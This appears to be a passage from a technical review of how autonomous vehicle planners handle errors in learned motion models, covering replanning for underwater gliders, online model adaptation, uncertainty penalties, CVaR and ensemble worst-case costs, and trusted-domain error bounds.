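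Errors from missing data violate the other assumptions too. If a model underestimates slip on a wet bank, it probably does so at every step across the bank and on every visit. Such errors don't average to zero and aren't independent from step to step, but because they repeat, a vehicle can learn from them.

### Replanning at every surfacing

An underwater glider sinks and rises by changing its buoyancy, and its wings turn part of that motion into forward travel. Under water it cannot communicate or determine its position precisely. *Online Navigation Planning for Long-term Autonomous Operation of Underwater Gliders* (Darvariu, Reed and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that issues new waypoints each time the glider surfaces, after dives of roughly three or four hours. The glider gets a GPS fix and spends 5 to 10 minutes sending its scientific data by satellite. Meanwhile, a server on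 shore combines the new position with seabed depths and current forecasts, which it downloads daily. The server compares several headings to either side of the direct line to the goal by simulating sequences of dives. It runs eight parallel searches of 5,000 or 10,000 trials each and chooses the heading by majority vote among them. The glider receives one waypoint on that heading and up to two backup waypoints that lead straight to the goal, in case the next transmission fails.

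The predictions are poor. In three North Sea deployments, gliders surfaced an average of 1.1 to 1.6 kilometres from the predicted point, on dives that covered 2.7 to 5.7 kilometres. In the MOGli deployment, the glider needed about eight dives to travel between two goals 17 kilometres apart. Eight uncorrected errors of 1.4 kilometres would add up to about 4 kilometres if their directions were independent, and to more than 11 if they all pointed the same way. The GPS fix removes the accumulated position error, so each plan starts from the right place.

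Darvariu and colleagues compared their planner with the standard method, which doesn't use forecasts and re-aims the glider straight at the goal each time it surfaces. The table gives averages per crossing.

| Deployment | Hours, planner | Hours, straight to goal | Kilometres, planner | Kilometres, straight to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOGli | 22.7 | 23.1 | 20.5 | 22.6 |
| eSWEETS³ North | 28.9 | 40.4 | 38.4 | 49.1 |
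| eSWEETS³ South | 26.8 | 21.4 | 33.0 | 29.3 |

Only the reduction in path length in MOGli was statistically significant. In the other two deployments, the methods ran mostly in separate weeks, so they may have met different currents. Both methods correct the glider's course at every surfacing, so the comparison measures the value of forecasts and search rather than replanning. The planner also uses more than a best estimate, because its simulator adds random errors to the currents and the glider's motion. The strongest evidence for replanning is that the gliders completed 84 crossings in about three months of autonomous operation despite such inaccurate predictions.

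Corrections can also fail to arrive, or arrive too late. In preliminary deployments, about 89 per cent of transmissions to the glider succeeded, and failures often came in a row during bad weather. A glider that misses an update follows its old list of waypoints and may turn back towards one it should have left behind. Near a floating wind farm off Scotland, the operators drew boundaries to keep two gliders away from the turbines and shipping lanes. Because of strong tides, one glider still surfaced outside its boundary 27 times, a fifth of the total, and the other did so four times. The system sent the glider towards the middle of the permitted area, but could do so only after it had surfaced outside.

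### Learning from errors during the run

Replanning from the correct position helps little if the planner then repeats the mistake. Faroni and Berenson studied this problem with a planner that grows a tree of simulated motions from the start towards the goal. Engineers estimate the model's error in advance, and the planner favors motions with a low estimated error. But the estimate can be wrong. In Faroni and Berenson's simulated scenes, a drift pushes a point robot to the right. The estimate gives the drift's strength correctly but leaves out that even a weak drift next to an obstacle ends in a collision.

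The robot stops when it strays too far from the planned path. The program then flags the executed motions with unusually large errors and records their surroundings as a small grid of free and blocked points, together with the error estimated in advance. Before replanning, it changes the cost of every candidate motion $\tau$ to

$$c(\tau)=m(\tau)+p(\tau)\,C+\bigl(1-p(\tau)\bigr)\,\hat e(\tau)$$

where $m$ is the error estimated in advance, $p$ the estimated probability that the motion is unreliable, $C$ a fixed penalty and $\hat e$ a weighted average of the errors observed so far, in which similar motions count for more. The program also samples fewer motions of the kind that failed. Because it compares surroundings instead of coordinates, a collision with one obstacle raises the cost of passing close to others.

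These updates raised the share of trials in which the planner reached the goal within ten replans from 40 to 97 per cent in the easier scene and from 27 to 75 per cent in the harder one. In the harder scene, updating only the cost left the success rate at 27 per cent, while updating only the sampling raised it to 54 per cent. On a real robot arm carrying a 3.6-kilogram dumbbell, the updates raised success from 27 to 46 per cent. The results favour correction over a fixed estimate of uncertainty, since the planner without updates had such an estimate and kept returning to similar paths. They also depend on the robot being able to stop safely. The point robot and the arm lost only time when they hit something, and Faroni and Berenson did not test a vehicle.

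An alternative is to leave the planner's costs alone and correct the model. Levy, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Learning Online Dynamics Model Adaptation in Off-Road Autonomous Driving*, did this on a full-size off-road vehicle. Its motion model combines physical formulas with a neural network that corrects the tyre forces. Retraining the whole network during a drive would take too long, so the program adjusts only a small set of numbers $\theta$, which determine how the network blends several versions of its last layer and what constant it adds. Five times a second, a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating estimates from noisy measurements, compares the measured velocities $v$ with the velocities $\hat v$ that the model predicted over the past 0.2 seconds:

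$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\gamma K\,(v-\hat v)$$

The gain $K$ sets how strongly the program reacts to an error, and $\gamma$ shrinks the update when the vehicle is barely moving. Levy and colleagues trained the layers and the filter settings on 9.5 hours of driving. In each training example, the filter adapted to 20 seconds of driving and the model then predicted the next five. Training reduced the error of that prediction. This is called meta-learning because it optimises how well the model learns. The filter also tracks how uncertain $\theta$ is, but the MPPI planner receives only the latest values of $\theta$, so it plans on the best estimate.

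In the field test the vehicle drove three laps of a winding course, four times with adaptation and four times without.

| Average per run | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.88 m | 3.10 m |
| Crossings of the track limit | 8.0 | 3.3 |
| Crossings of the rollover limit | 13 | 3.8 |
| Time beyond the rollover limit | 6.6 s | 0.9 s |
| Time to finish | 155 s | 131 s |

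The rollover limit is a minimum load on the wheels of either side, so crossing it is a warning rather than an accident. Both versions replanned 30 times a second, or about once every 20 centimetres of travel. The counts in the first column are still high, so fast replanning helps little when the model stays wrong. Adaptation made the vehicle faster and safer, though it still crossed the rollover limit nearly four times per run.

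The results were less clear in simulation. On two steep maps, the adapted vehicle crossed the rollover limit less often but took more than a fifth longer to finish. On a gentler map crowded with obstacles, adaptation cut the prediction error from 7.6 to 2.2 metres, but the average number of crossings rose from 3.6 to 5.3. That rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that a smaller average error does not necessarily mean fewer dangerous moments.

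Adaptation also cannot improve the model until the vehicle's motion provides informative data. Levy and colleagues note that driving straight over flat ground may not reveal enough about the tyres. A vehicle that reaches a muddy bend after a long straight may therefore enter it with a model that fits the straight.

### A better model

A more accurate model gives the planner fewer opportunities to exploit errors, as in the earlier example with twenty uncertain routes. One way to improve the model is to use data from beyond the range of the vehicle's sensors. The learned map by Viswanath and colleagues draws on satellite images with 30-centimetre pixels and on GPS tracks uploaded by users of OpenStreetMap, a public map project. Their planner subtracts each cell's score from 1 to get a cost, with no term for uncertainty, and sends the waypoints of a low-cost path to an MPPI planner on the robot.

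They tested the system on a Clearpath Warthog, a wheeled robot, at up to 2 metres per second on seven routes at two Texas sites that were not in the training data. On four routes they also ran the short-range planner alone, which steered towards the goal and avoided the obstacles its sensors detected. Human drivers covered these four routes in 1,659 metres. The long-range system needed 5.5 per cent more distance and the short-range planner 13.9 per cent more. Operators intervened twice with the long-range system and 14 times without it, although 8 of the 14 interventions occurred on one route. Over all seven routes, the long-range system's extra distance averaged 7.4 per cent, and operators intervened 8 times.

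On one route, the short-range planner could not detect the flat ground beyond an embankment. It drove the robot up the slope and dangerously close to a lake, whereas the long-range planner went around. Any usable overhead map, learned or not, might have prevented that mistake. The field trial compared a system with overhead data and a global search against one with neither, and no run used a hand-made map, so the results cannot show how much learning contributed.

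In an offline comparison on 356 recorded drives at held-out sites, Viswanath and colleagues generated four paths per map and measured how far the closest one strayed from the human route. The average was 61.3 metres for the learned map, 68.4 for a map that combined slope, roughness and similar measurements with weights tuned by hand for each site, and 108.4 for a plain height map. The learned map's paths were thus about 10 per cent closer to the human routes than the hand-tuned map's, and it needed no tuning at new sites. However, a path that resembles a human route is not necessarily safe. The model also learned little about terrain from the GPS tracks alone. Trained only on them, it scored heavily used corridors just 0.019 higher than rarely used alternatives, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding training targets from the laser scans widened the gap to 0.124, and adding targets from mapped trails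 and past tracks brought it to 0.200. Much of the map's value therefore comes from measured geometry and from rules that engineers wrote to interpret it.

The system also relied on replanning where the map was out of date. When the robot met an unmapped heap of sand, the local planner stopped it, the global planner penalized routes through that spot, and the robot reached the goal another way.

### When a correction comes too late

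The sand heap was visible, the robot was slow and the ground behind it was firm. Correction works when the error shows up early and the vehicle can undo it. For a hazard that the sensors can see, the vehicle needs a distance of at least

$$d=v\,t_r+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to react and stop, where $v$ is its speed, $t_r$ the reaction time and $a$ the braking deceleration. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, this is 0.9 metres at the Warthog's top speed of 2 metres per second. At 5.8 metres per second, the average speed of Levy and colleagues' adapted vehicle, it is 5.4 metres. At 15 metres per second, close to the highest speed in their training data, it is 31 metres, and loose gravel would lengthen it further. An error in predicted grip gives even less warning, because it shows only once the wheels are on the bad ground.

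Soft soil can trap a vehicle even at walking pace. Huhne (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Processes*, recounts that the Mars rover Spirit became stuck in soft soil in May 2009, which ended its operation. The later rover Curiosity sank into sand by up to 30 per cent of its wheel diameter on several occasions, but an automatic stop and corrective manoeuvres freed it each time. Neither case tested a learned planner, but both show that a new route is useful in soft soil only if the vehicle stops while its wheels can still drive it out.

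Planning on the best estimate therefore suits gliders in open water and slow robots on firm, visible ground, because errors usually just delay them and they can turn round. It is a poor choice for rovers on soft soil, fast off-road vehicles close to their rollover limit, and any vehicle at a crater edge. Manoharan and colleagues' vehicle fell into a crater when its planner lacked the uncertainty term. Frequent replanning does not remove the problem by itself. In a Stanford experiment with an ensemble of models, MPC replanned at every step and still diverged.

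Whether this approach suits a vehicle can depend on where it operates. A glider that drifts a kilometre off course in open sea is delayed by some hours, but the same drift near a wind farm may cause the operators to lose the glider. Viswanath and colleagues let the Warthog navigate with the short-range planner on four routes. They judged that method too dangerous near quarry edges and on long missions, and did not try it on the other three routes.

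## Adding uncertainty to the cost of a route

When a vehicle may not be able to undo a mistake, the planner can account for uncertainty before it commits to a route. One way is to add a penalty for uncertainty to the route's cost. The planner can then still choose a route over poorly known ground, but only if that route would otherwise beat the alternatives by a large enough margin. Designers have to decide how to compute the penalty and how large to make it.

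### Mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation

The simplest charge is an uncertainty penalty proportional to the standard deviation. With $\mu(r)$ for the predicted cost of route $r$ and $\sigma(r)$ for the standard deviation of that prediction, the planner picks the route with the lowest

$$\mu(r)+\kappa\,\sigma(r)$$

The weight $\kappa$ sets how much caution the planner applies. At $\kappa=0$ it plans on the best estimate.

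In the earlier example, the well-known route costs 10 and the uncertain routes truly cost 12, but their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. Setting $\kappa=1$ adds 2 to each uncertain estimate. The planner now prefers an uncertain route to the known one only if its original estimate is more than two standard deviations below the true cost, instead of one. The table shows the chance that the planner wrongly picks an uncertain route, and the $\kappa$ that would keep this chance at 5 per cent.

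| Uncertain routes | κ = 0 | κ = 1 | κ = 2 | κ needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 82% | 21% | 1.3% | 1.6 |
| 20 | 97% | 37% | 2.7% | 1.8 |

With $\kappa=1$ and five uncertain routes, the average true cost of the chosen route falls from 11.2 to 10.2. With twenty, it falls from 11.9 to only 10.7. A wider search needs a larger $\kappa$ because each extra route is another chance for an estimate to fall far below the truth. The required $\kappa$ grows slowly, since the lowest of $n$ independent, normally distributed estimates is on average at most about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations below their mean. For 512 independent routes, it would be 2.7. In most planners the candidate routes overlap and partly share their errors, so the effective number of routes is smaller than the number of rollouts. Even so, tuning $\kappa$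 with a small search and later enlarging the search reduces the protection.

The penalty also discourages good routes. Suppose a single uncertain route truly costs 8, with the same standard deviation of 2, so the vehicle should take it. The planner chooses this route 84 per cent of the time without a penalty, 50 per cent with $\kappa=1$, and 21 per cent with $\kappa=1.8$.

Most planners add up the cost of a route step by step, so the uncertainties of the steps must also be combined. Take a route of 20 steps, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of about 2.2. If the model makes the same error at every step, the total has a standard deviation of 10. A graph search can only add edge costs, so a designer who adds a penalty of $\kappa\sigma$ to every edge in effect assumes the second case. That assumption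 suits errors from missing data but makes the penalty too large for random slip on gravel.

### Averages, tails and worst cases

A charge can also arise without any $\kappa$, from averaging over several models. *Optimal mean-time path planning for unmanned underwater vehicles* starts from $n$ forecasts of the ocean current, each with a probability $p_i$. If $T_i(\gamma)$ is the time a vehicle would need to follow path $\gamma$ under forecast $i$, the planner looks for the path with the smallest

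$$\bar T(\gamma)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\,T_i(\gamma)$$

Disagreement between forecasts can raise the average cost even though the formula contains no penalty for it. Suppose a vehicle that moves through the water at 1 metre per second has to cover a kilometre. One forecast gives a following current of 0.5 metres per second, and another, equally likely, gives an opposing current of the same strength. The trip takes 667 seconds with the first and 2,000 with the second, an average of 1,333. A planner that averaged the currents first would calculate a trip of 1,000 seconds in still water. It would therefore reject a 1.2-kilometre detour through water where both forecasts show no current, although the detour takes 1,200 seconds, less than the direct route's average. With currents of 0.2 metres per second, the average is only about 4 per cent longer than the still-water time, so the effect matters mainly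 when the current is strong compared with the vehicle's speed.

In tests with invented currents, the path with the shortest average time often lies between the best paths for the individual forecasts, and it shifts towards a forecast's best path as that forecast becomes more likely. In one example, however, a large vortex drifts left in one forecast and right in the other, and the path with the shortest average time resembles neither forecast's best path. The method requires the vehicle to be faster than the current in every forecast. It is also risk-neutral, so ten minutes saved under one forecast offset ten minutes lost under another, equally likely one. It therefore offers no protection against a rare but very bad outcome.

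Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, looks only at bad outcomes. For a level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, it is the average cost in the worst $1-\alpha$ share of cases. At $\alpha=0.95$, for example, the planner compares routes by their average cost in the worst 5 per cent of cases. If the cost is normally distributed,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\mu+\frac{\varphi(z_\alpha)}{1-\alpha}\,\sigma$$

where $\varphi$ is the bell curve and $z_\alpha$ the point below which a share $\alpha$ of it lies. This is the mean plus $\kappa$ standard deviations again, with $\kappa$ about 1.75 for $\alpha=0.9$ and 2.06 for $\alpha=0.95$.

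The two measures differ when the costs are lopsided. Suppose a route costs 100 in 19 cases out of 20 and 300 in the remaining case, when the vehicle gets stuck. Its mean is 110 and its standard deviation about 44. Another route has the same mean and standard deviation but a bell-shaped spread of costs. With $\kappa=2.06$ both routes score 200. CVaR at 0.95 also gives 200 for the bell-shaped route but 300 for the route on which the vehicle can get stuck. The price is that the planner needs a good estimate of the tail, the part of the distribution with the fewest data. Two off-road planners use this measure: STEP applies it to the cost of crossing each patch of terrain, and EVORA, mentioned earlier for its test of unfamiliar ground, applies it to predicted traction. (STEP is unrelated to STEPP, the system that learns from people walking.)

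A planner can go further and judge each route by its worst prediction. With an ensemble of models $f_1,\dots,f_M$ and $C(r,f_i)$ for the cost of route $r$ according to model $i$, it solves

$$\min_{r}\;\max_{i}\;C(r,f_i)$$

If the models' cost predictions are normally distributed around the true cost, the highest of two predictions is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the true cost, and the highest of ten is 1.54 above it. These are the same figures that gave the average disappointment earlier, but here they measure how much the planner overestimates the cost. Adding models to the ensemble therefore has the same effect as raising $\kappa$, making the planner more cautious even when the models are no less accurate.

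Zhou, Cao and colleagues tested this rule on a simulated left turn across traffic in *Long-Tail Prediction Uncertainty Aware Trajectory Planning for Self-driving Vehicles* (2022). Their networks predict how other vehicles will move, and a trajectory gets an infinite cost if any one network predicts that it leads to a collision. The "common cases" in the table are the 10% of driving situations with the most training data.

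| Models in the ensemble | Plans without a collision | Average planned speed | Speed in common cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.09% | 6.89 m/s | 6.38 m/s |
| 2 | 99.23% | 6.66 m/s | 6.35 m/s |
| 5 | 99.61% | 5.91 m/s | 6.33 m/s |
| 10 | 99.65% | 5.63 m/s | 6.27 m/s |

Using ten models cut the share of plans that led to a collision from 1.91 to 0.35 per cent and reduced speed by 18 per cent. Speed fell by less than 2 per cent in common cases, where the models agreed, so the planner mostly slowed the vehicle where data were scarce, as intended. Adding the second model improved safety the most and reduced speed only slightly, whereas going from five to ten models slowed the vehicle by another 5 per cent and prevented very few collisions. Zhou and colleagues tested the planner in driving situations recreated from their training collection, so the results give little evidence about situations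 that the collection lacks.

### Origins in reinforcement learning

Planning with a model's uncertainty goes back at least to the 1990s. In the 1996 paper on control learning mentioned earlier, Schneider used a regression model's uncertainty estimates to keep a simulated system away from catastrophic failures during learning. PETS (2018), short for probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling, brought ensembles of neural networks into MPC. It simulates each candidate action sequence with different members of the ensemble and averages the resulting costs, so it is risk-neutral like the underwater planner.

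Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019), in *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, added an explicit penalty. They had 45 minutes of traffic-camera recordings from a stretch of the I-80 motorway, with 5,596 car trajectories. From these they trained a network to predict what a driver would see next. They then used its predictions to train a policy, a second network that chooses the steering and acceleration. The policy learned to minimize

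$$\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Bigl[C(\hat s_{t+i})+\kappa\,U(\hat s_{t+i})\Bigr]$$

Here $\hat s$ is a predicted state and $C$ is its cost, which grows with closeness to other cars and overlap with lane markings. To compute $U$, they ran Monte Carlo dropout on the prediction network and added up the variances of its outputs. This measures only epistemic uncertainty. Sudden lane changes by other drivers make motorway traffic hard to predict even with ample data, and a penalty on total uncertainty would have included that unpredictability too.

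In the test, the policy controlled one car among recorded traffic, and a run succeeded if the car reached the end of the road segment without hitting another car or leaving the road. With a model that makes a single prediction for each action, the policy trained without the penalty never succeeded, and the policy trained with it succeeded in 69 per cent of runs. The best version, which used a model that can predict several futures, succeeded in 75 per cent. Holding speed and direction constant succeeded in 16 per cent.

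The unpenalized policy failed because it had learned to steer into situations where the model wrongly predicted a low cost, a clear case of model exploitation. Its average predicted driving cost was 0.05, better than the 0.13 of a penalized policy, but its uncertainty score was 1,081 against 0.4. The two single-prediction policies differed only in the penalty. The task also made exploitation easy, because the policy trained on a fixed set of recordings and never experienced the consequences of its actions. The recorded cars could not react to the controlled one either, which probably made collisions more frequent.

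### A guarantee, and what it assumes

*MOPO* (2020), short for model-based offline policy optimization, gives the penalty a mathematical basis. Offline means that the program learns only from recorded data. Like the policy of Henaff and colleagues, the program trains inside a learned model, but the reward $r$ for each action $a$ in state $s$ becomes

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\kappa\,u(s,a)$$

where $u$ is an estimate of the model error. For a vehicle, this is the same as adding $\kappa u$ to the cost.

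The argument begins with the harm that a single wrong prediction can do. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ would really earn from state $s$ onwards, with later rewards discounted by the factor $\gamma$. Let $G(s,a)$ be the average of $V^\pi$ over the next states that the model predicts, minus its average over the next states that would really occur. If the model predicts firm ground where the vehicle will sink, $G$ is large and positive. Now imagine running the model for some number of steps and reality after that. Moving the switch from step $t$ to step $t+1$ changes the expected total by $\gamma^{t+1}G$. Adding up these changes leads from a drive that is entirely real to one that is entirely predicted, which gives

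$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi)=E_{\text{model}}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t\bigl(r(s_t,a_t)-\gamma\,G(s_t,a_t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Nobody knows $G$, but suppose that $|G|$ never exceeds $c\,u$ for some constant $c$. Replacing $G$ by this limit can only lower the right-hand side. With $\kappa=\gamma c$, the weight given in *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024), the result is

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi)\;\ge\;E_{\text{model}}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]$$

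The penalized score is thus a lower bound on the true return, however widely the program searches. In the earlier example, any fixed $\kappa$ eventually failed as the search widened, because normally distributed errors have no upper limit. This argument avoids that problem by assuming an upper limit on the errors.

A second result limits how much the caution can cost. Let $U(\pi)$ be the discounted total of $u$ along the predicted drive. The model can underestimate a policy's return by at most $\kappa U(\pi)$, and the penalty then subtracts the same amount again. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy with the best penalized score, it follows that for every other policy $\pi$

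$$J_{\text{true}}(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;J_{\text{true}}(\pi)-2\kappa\,U(\pi)$$

Suppose a familiar route has a true cost of 10 and a total uncertainty penalty of 0.2. The chosen route will then cost at most 10.4. If the best route crosses unknown ground and has a penalty of 15, the bound is too loose to be of much use in comparing the chosen route with it. The guarantee therefore ensures only that the chosen route is not much worse than the best route through well-modelled regions.

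The assumption about $u$ is difficult to satisfy. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that computing the true error term requires the real-world value function, which is unavailable, and that *MOPO* in practice relies on estimates from an ensemble. These estimates can be too small where the ensemble members share a mistake, and the inequality may then fail. Raising $\kappa$ can compensate, but no reasonable $\kappa$ will help if $u$ is close to zero where the error is large.

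### Deriving the size of the charge

The Stanford experiment in which MPC diverged despite constant replanning also tested a penalty whose weight is derived from the cost function. It was a 2025 student project, run entirely in simulation. The planner uses an ensemble of $M$ networks. The derivation assumes that the networks' errors in predicting the next state are independent and that each has mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. The mean of the $M$ predictions then has an error $\varepsilon$ with covariance $\Sigma/M$. The method estimates $\Sigma$ with the ensemble's sample covariance $\hat\Sigma$.

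To find out what such errors cost, the planner has to follow them through the rest of the plan. Let $e_k$ be the gap between the actual and the planned state at step $k$. The matrices $A_k$ and $B_k$ describe how the next state responds to small changes in the state and the command. Because the vehicle will correct itself on the way, the planner assumes a feedback rule that changes the command by $-K_ke_k$, so that

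$$e_{k+1}=(A_k-B_kK_k)\,e_k+\varepsilon_k$$

Each gap is therefore a sum of earlier errors, $e_j=\sum_{k<j}\Phi_{jk}\varepsilon_k$, where $\Phi_{jk}$ is the product of the matrices $A-BK$ for the steps in between. The cost of leaving the reference path is quadratic, $e_j^{\mathsf T}Qe_j$. If errors at different steps are uncorrelated, their cross terms average zero and the expected extra cost is

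$$E\Bigl[\sum_j e_j^{\mathsf T}Qe_j\Bigr]=\sum_k\frac{1}{M}\operatorname{tr}\bigl(\hat\Sigma(x_k,u_k)\,D_k\bigr),\qquad D_k=\sum_{j>k}\Phi_{jk}^{\mathsf T}\,Q\,\Phi_{jk}$$

$D_k$ replaces $\kappa$ and gives more weight to errors that the feedback corrects slowly. Its full version also includes the cost of the steering corrections. The trace term resembles the one in the linear theory of certainty equivalence, but here it can change which plan is best because $\hat\Sigma$ depends on the planned states and commands.

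This weight needs no tuning, but it depends on the networks' errors being independent. Networks trained on the same data tend to make some of the same mistakes. If the errors of any two networks have a correlation of 0.5, the sample covariance captures only half of each network's error variance $\sigma^2$. With five networks, the planner would then base its penalty on a variance of $0.1\sigma^2$, while the true variance of the mean prediction is $0.6\sigma^2$, so the penalty would be a sixth of what it should be.

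In the test, a small simulated vehicle followed 50 random paths across a room with three coloured tiles, each with a different grip. The networks had to infer the grip from camera images. A run counted as diverged if the vehicle finished more than half a metre from its goal.

| Planner | Median cost | Mean cost | Diverged |
|---|---|---|---|
| True physics | 0.051 | 0.065 | 0% |
| Fixed model with one average grip | 0.253 | 0.288 | 0% |
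| Ensemble, uncertainty ignored | 0.525 | 1.72 | 12% |
| Ensemble with the penalty | 0.169 | 0.412 | 2% |

The two ensemble planners used the same networks, so the difference between them shows the effect of the penalty. The penalty cut the median cost by two thirds and the number of diverged runs from six to one. With so few diverged runs, the true divergence rates could be closer together. In one run where the ensemble's disagreement was measured, the penalty removed most of the spikes, which supports the explanation.

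The ensemble without a penalty had more than twice the median cost of the fixed model, even though the fixed model included no information about the tiles. This shows the harm of trusting a learned model too much. However, the fixed model's formula for the sideways tyre force had the same form as the simulator's, with only the grip wrong, an advantage that a crude model would lack on real terrain.

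Whether the fixed model or the penalized ensemble is better depends on what the designer wants. The penalized ensemble did better in a typical run, with a median cost of 0.169 against 0.253, but the fixed model had the lower mean cost and never diverged. The uncertainty range for the penalized ensemble's mean runs from 0.11 to 0.71 and includes the fixed model's whole range, so it is unclear from this test which has the lower mean cost. On this evidence, the fixed model would still be the safer choice for a vehicle that a single divergence could destroy. The planner with the true physics did far better than both, a gap that a better model might close.

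### Charging only where uncertainty can do harm

These penalties all treat uncertainty as bad in itself or derive its cost from a simple formula. An uncertain prediction of the vehicle's position hardly matters in an open field, but between two trees it can mean a crash. *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues, 2026) reports that direct penalties on uncertainty were hard to tune for varied terrain, because high speed always brings large uncertainty and a vehicle should be able to drive fast in the open. The paper's planner instead checks what the vehicle would hit if the prediction were wrong.

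A belief, in this context, is a probability distribution over the states the vehicle may be in. The learned model predicts a whole sequence of such distributions, 250 steps of 0.02 seconds, so it looks five seconds ahead. Physical formulas for the tyres and engine, corrected by a neural network, give the mean $\hat x_t$. The covariance $\hat P_t$ covers position, heading and forward speed and develops according to

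$$\hat P_{t+1}=A_t\hat P_tA_t^{\mathsf T}+\hat Q_t\,\Delta t$$

The matrix $A_t$ comes from the physical formulas and carries existing uncertainty forward. A second network predicts $\hat Q_t$, the uncertainty that each step adds. Training minimizes, over the full five seconds of recorded drives,

$$\sum_t\Bigl[\tfrac12(x_t-\hat x_t)^{\mathsf T}\hat P_t^{-1}(x_t-\hat x_t)+\tfrac12\ln|\hat P_t|\Bigr]$$

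plus a smaller term for the states outside the covariance. An error that is large compared with the predicted spread raises this sum, and so does a needlessly wide spread. The networks therefore learn how errors accumulate over many steps instead of fitting each step separately. In tests on recorded data, most variants of the model predicted positions about equally well and differed mainly in the uncertainty they gave, so a check of average accuracy would not have told them apart.

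The predicted spread is too wide for planning because it is calculated as if nobody corrects the vehicle for five seconds. The planner narrows it by adding feedback to $A_t$, much as the Stanford planner does. Gibson and colleagues set the feedback gains by hand and describe the step as a heuristic.

The planner then turns each distribution into nine test points. One is the mean, and the other eight lie at

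$$\hat x_t\pm c_\sigma L_j,\qquad \hat P_t=LL^{\mathsf T}$$

where the $L_j$ are four directions of uncertainty and $c_\sigma$ sets how far out the points lie. The planner computes the cost of obstacles, rollover, slip and excessive speed at every point and keeps the highest total. This is CVaR in the limit $\alpha=1$. In the open, all nine points have similar costs and a wide spread adds little. Near a tree, one of the points may lie inside the trunk, and the cost jumps.

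The setting $c_\sigma$ resembles $\kappa$, but it multiplies a distance instead of a cost. For a vehicle 1.5 metres wide whose sideways position has a standard deviation of 30 centimetres, $c_\sigma=2$ requires a gap of roughly 2.7 metres and $c_\sigma=1$ requires roughly 2.1 metres. Because the uncertainty shrinks at lower speed, the planner can get through a narrow gap by slowing down. Choosing the worst point at every time step makes the planner somewhat more cautious, since the worst point may be on the left at one moment and on the right at the next, and no single path would pass through both.

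Gibson and colleagues ran the system on a full-size off-road vehicle, a Polaris RZR, with about 18,000 rollouts per plan. The vehicle had GPS waypoints but no prior map. On its longest reported drive, it covered about 3.3 kilometres of fields, tree groves and trail in 8.7 minutes, at an average of 6.2 metres per second, with the planner's settings unchanged throughout. The drive ended at a creek, where reflections off the water made the vehicle's map show a deep ditch. On another drive, the vehicle slid sideways in mud at up to 5 metres per second without hitting anything. It also passed between a tree and a ditch more than a metre deep, where a vehicle had rolled over under an earlier system that limited speed through hand-written rules.

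These drives show that the method works on a real vehicle in difficult terrain. They do not measure how much of the success comes from the uncertainty estimate, because no run repeated the course with only the estimate switched off. The old system that rolled over may have differed in other ways. Repeated tests were also hard to compare because the vehicle flattened vegetation, which made its path easier the next time.

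A more controlled comparison took place on clear trails, where the vehicle drove the same waypoints once with each of two risk settings.

| | $c_\sigma=2$ | $c_\sigma=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the first stretch (1.92 km) | 204 s | 179 s |
| Average speed | 9.5 m/s | 10.75 m/s |
| Time on the second stretch (just over 1 km) | 99 s | 93 s |
| Average speed | 10.3 m/s | 11 m/s |

Halving $c_\sigma$ reduced the travel time by 12 per cent on the first stretch and 6 per cent on the second. The difference might have been larger without a safety device that cut the throttle at about 13.4 metres per second, and did so more often at the lower setting. With one run per setting, the test shows that changing this single number can change the vehicle's speed, but not how much risk the extra speed brings.

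Gibson and colleagues note that the model captures essentially only aleatoric uncertainty and learns an average over all the terrain in its training drives. It received no images of the ground, so it could not anticipate the slides in the mud. On a surface unlike any in the training data, the predicted spread could be far too narrow, and all nine points would then lie close to a wrong mean. Gibson and colleagues suggest combining such models in an ensemble, whose disagreement could add the missing epistemic uncertainty.

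## Keeping plans where the model's error is bounded

A planner that only penalizes uncertainty will still cross an unmapped marsh if the predicted saving is large enough, even though that prediction may be badly wrong there. Some researchers therefore bar the planner from such regions, whatever the predicted saving.

It is hard to decide which regions to close. GP-navigation barred cells with high variance but still failed often in the test on hidden ground. A threshold on variance does not by itself limit how far the vehicle can stray from its predicted path. A trusted domain does limit this distance. It is a set of states and actions within which model error stays below a known value, either with certainty or with a stated probability.

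### From training errors to a limit on all errors

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, start from the model's errors at its training points, which engineers can compute. Let $z$ stand for a state together with an action, $f(z)$ for the true next state and $g(z)$ for the predicted one. The error is $E(z)=f(z)-g(z)$. Its Lipschitz constant $L$ is the most that the error can change per unit of distance between two points:

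$$\lVert E(z)-E(z')\rVert\le L\,\lVert z-z'\rVert$$

For a new point $z$ whose nearest training point is $\bar z$, it follows that

$$\lVert E(z)\rVert=\lVert E(z)-E(\bar z)+E(\bar z)\rVert\le L\,\lVert z-\bar z\rVert+\lVert E(\bar z)\rVert$$

Let $b$ be the spacing of the data, the farthest that any point in the domain lies from its nearest training point, and let $e_T$ be the largest training error. Then everywhere in the domain

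$$\lVert E(z)\rVert\le\varepsilon=L\,b+e_T$$

With $L=0.5$, a spacing of 0.1 and a training error of 0.02, the limit is $0.05+0.02=0.07$. Halving the spacing would lower it to 0.045, and halving the training error would lower it to 0.06. $L$ describes the model's error, not the vehicle's motion, so a vehicle that reacts sharply to its commands can still have a small $L$ if the model reproduces the reaction.

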